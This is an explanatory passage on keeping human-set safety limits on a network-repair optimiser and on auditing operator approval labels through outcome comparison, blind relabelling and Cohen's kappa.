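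Someone also has to update the limits, because a fixed rule can be wrong for the situation, as the cloud provider's threshold for disabling links sometimes was. A 30% rule could block safe repairs after the company adds capacity, or allow dangerous ones after it takes on a large customer.

Limits therefore depend on human judgment too, but people can make that judgment in advance, with time to study the network. The engineers who plan capacity are probably the best people to own the limits, and they should review them after every outage or major change. The optimiser should not adjust the limits in response to operators' clicks, because the bad labels that distorted the objective would then weaken the limits too.

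### Auditing the labels

A company can also look for the wrong labels directly. Three kinds of audit find different errors.

**Comparing approvals with later outcomes** can reveal decisions that looked right but turned out badly, like many of the purchases in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. Rare harms are harder to find this way. If each removal has a 1% chance of causing an outage, the company needs about 300 approved removals for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such outage. It also needs to compare those removals with similar faults where the link stayed on, since some outages would have happened anyway.

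Operators don't see the outcome of a plan they refuse, but a simulation can help estimate it. Xu and colleagues copied their simulated experiments at recorded decisions, then ran the model's chosen action and five alternatives from the same point. In three-dimensional reconstruction, models that received only the score chose the most beneficial action 2% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. With residuals, they chose it 34% of the time. This audit covered few problems, but the network company could simulate refused repairs in the same way if its simulator is accurate enough.

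**Relabelling a sample with fuller information** can find errors caused by haste or a poor screen. It extends the random recheck of approvals that would help with NPO's log. The company should include refusals too and hide the original answers from reviewers. It could give some reviewers only more time, and others both more time and the capacity chart. If answers change mainly when people see the chart, the problem is the screen rather than haste. If 8 of 100 answers change, the true rate of change is probably between about 4% and 15%. The audit can't find errors caused by information the reviewers still lack.

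**Measuring agreement between operators** can find unclear instructions, careless labelling and real differences in what people want. Raw agreement can mislead, because two operators who each approve 95% of plans at random will still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two operators agree on 92% of plans, kappa is only about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 would not rule out a mistake that all the operators share.
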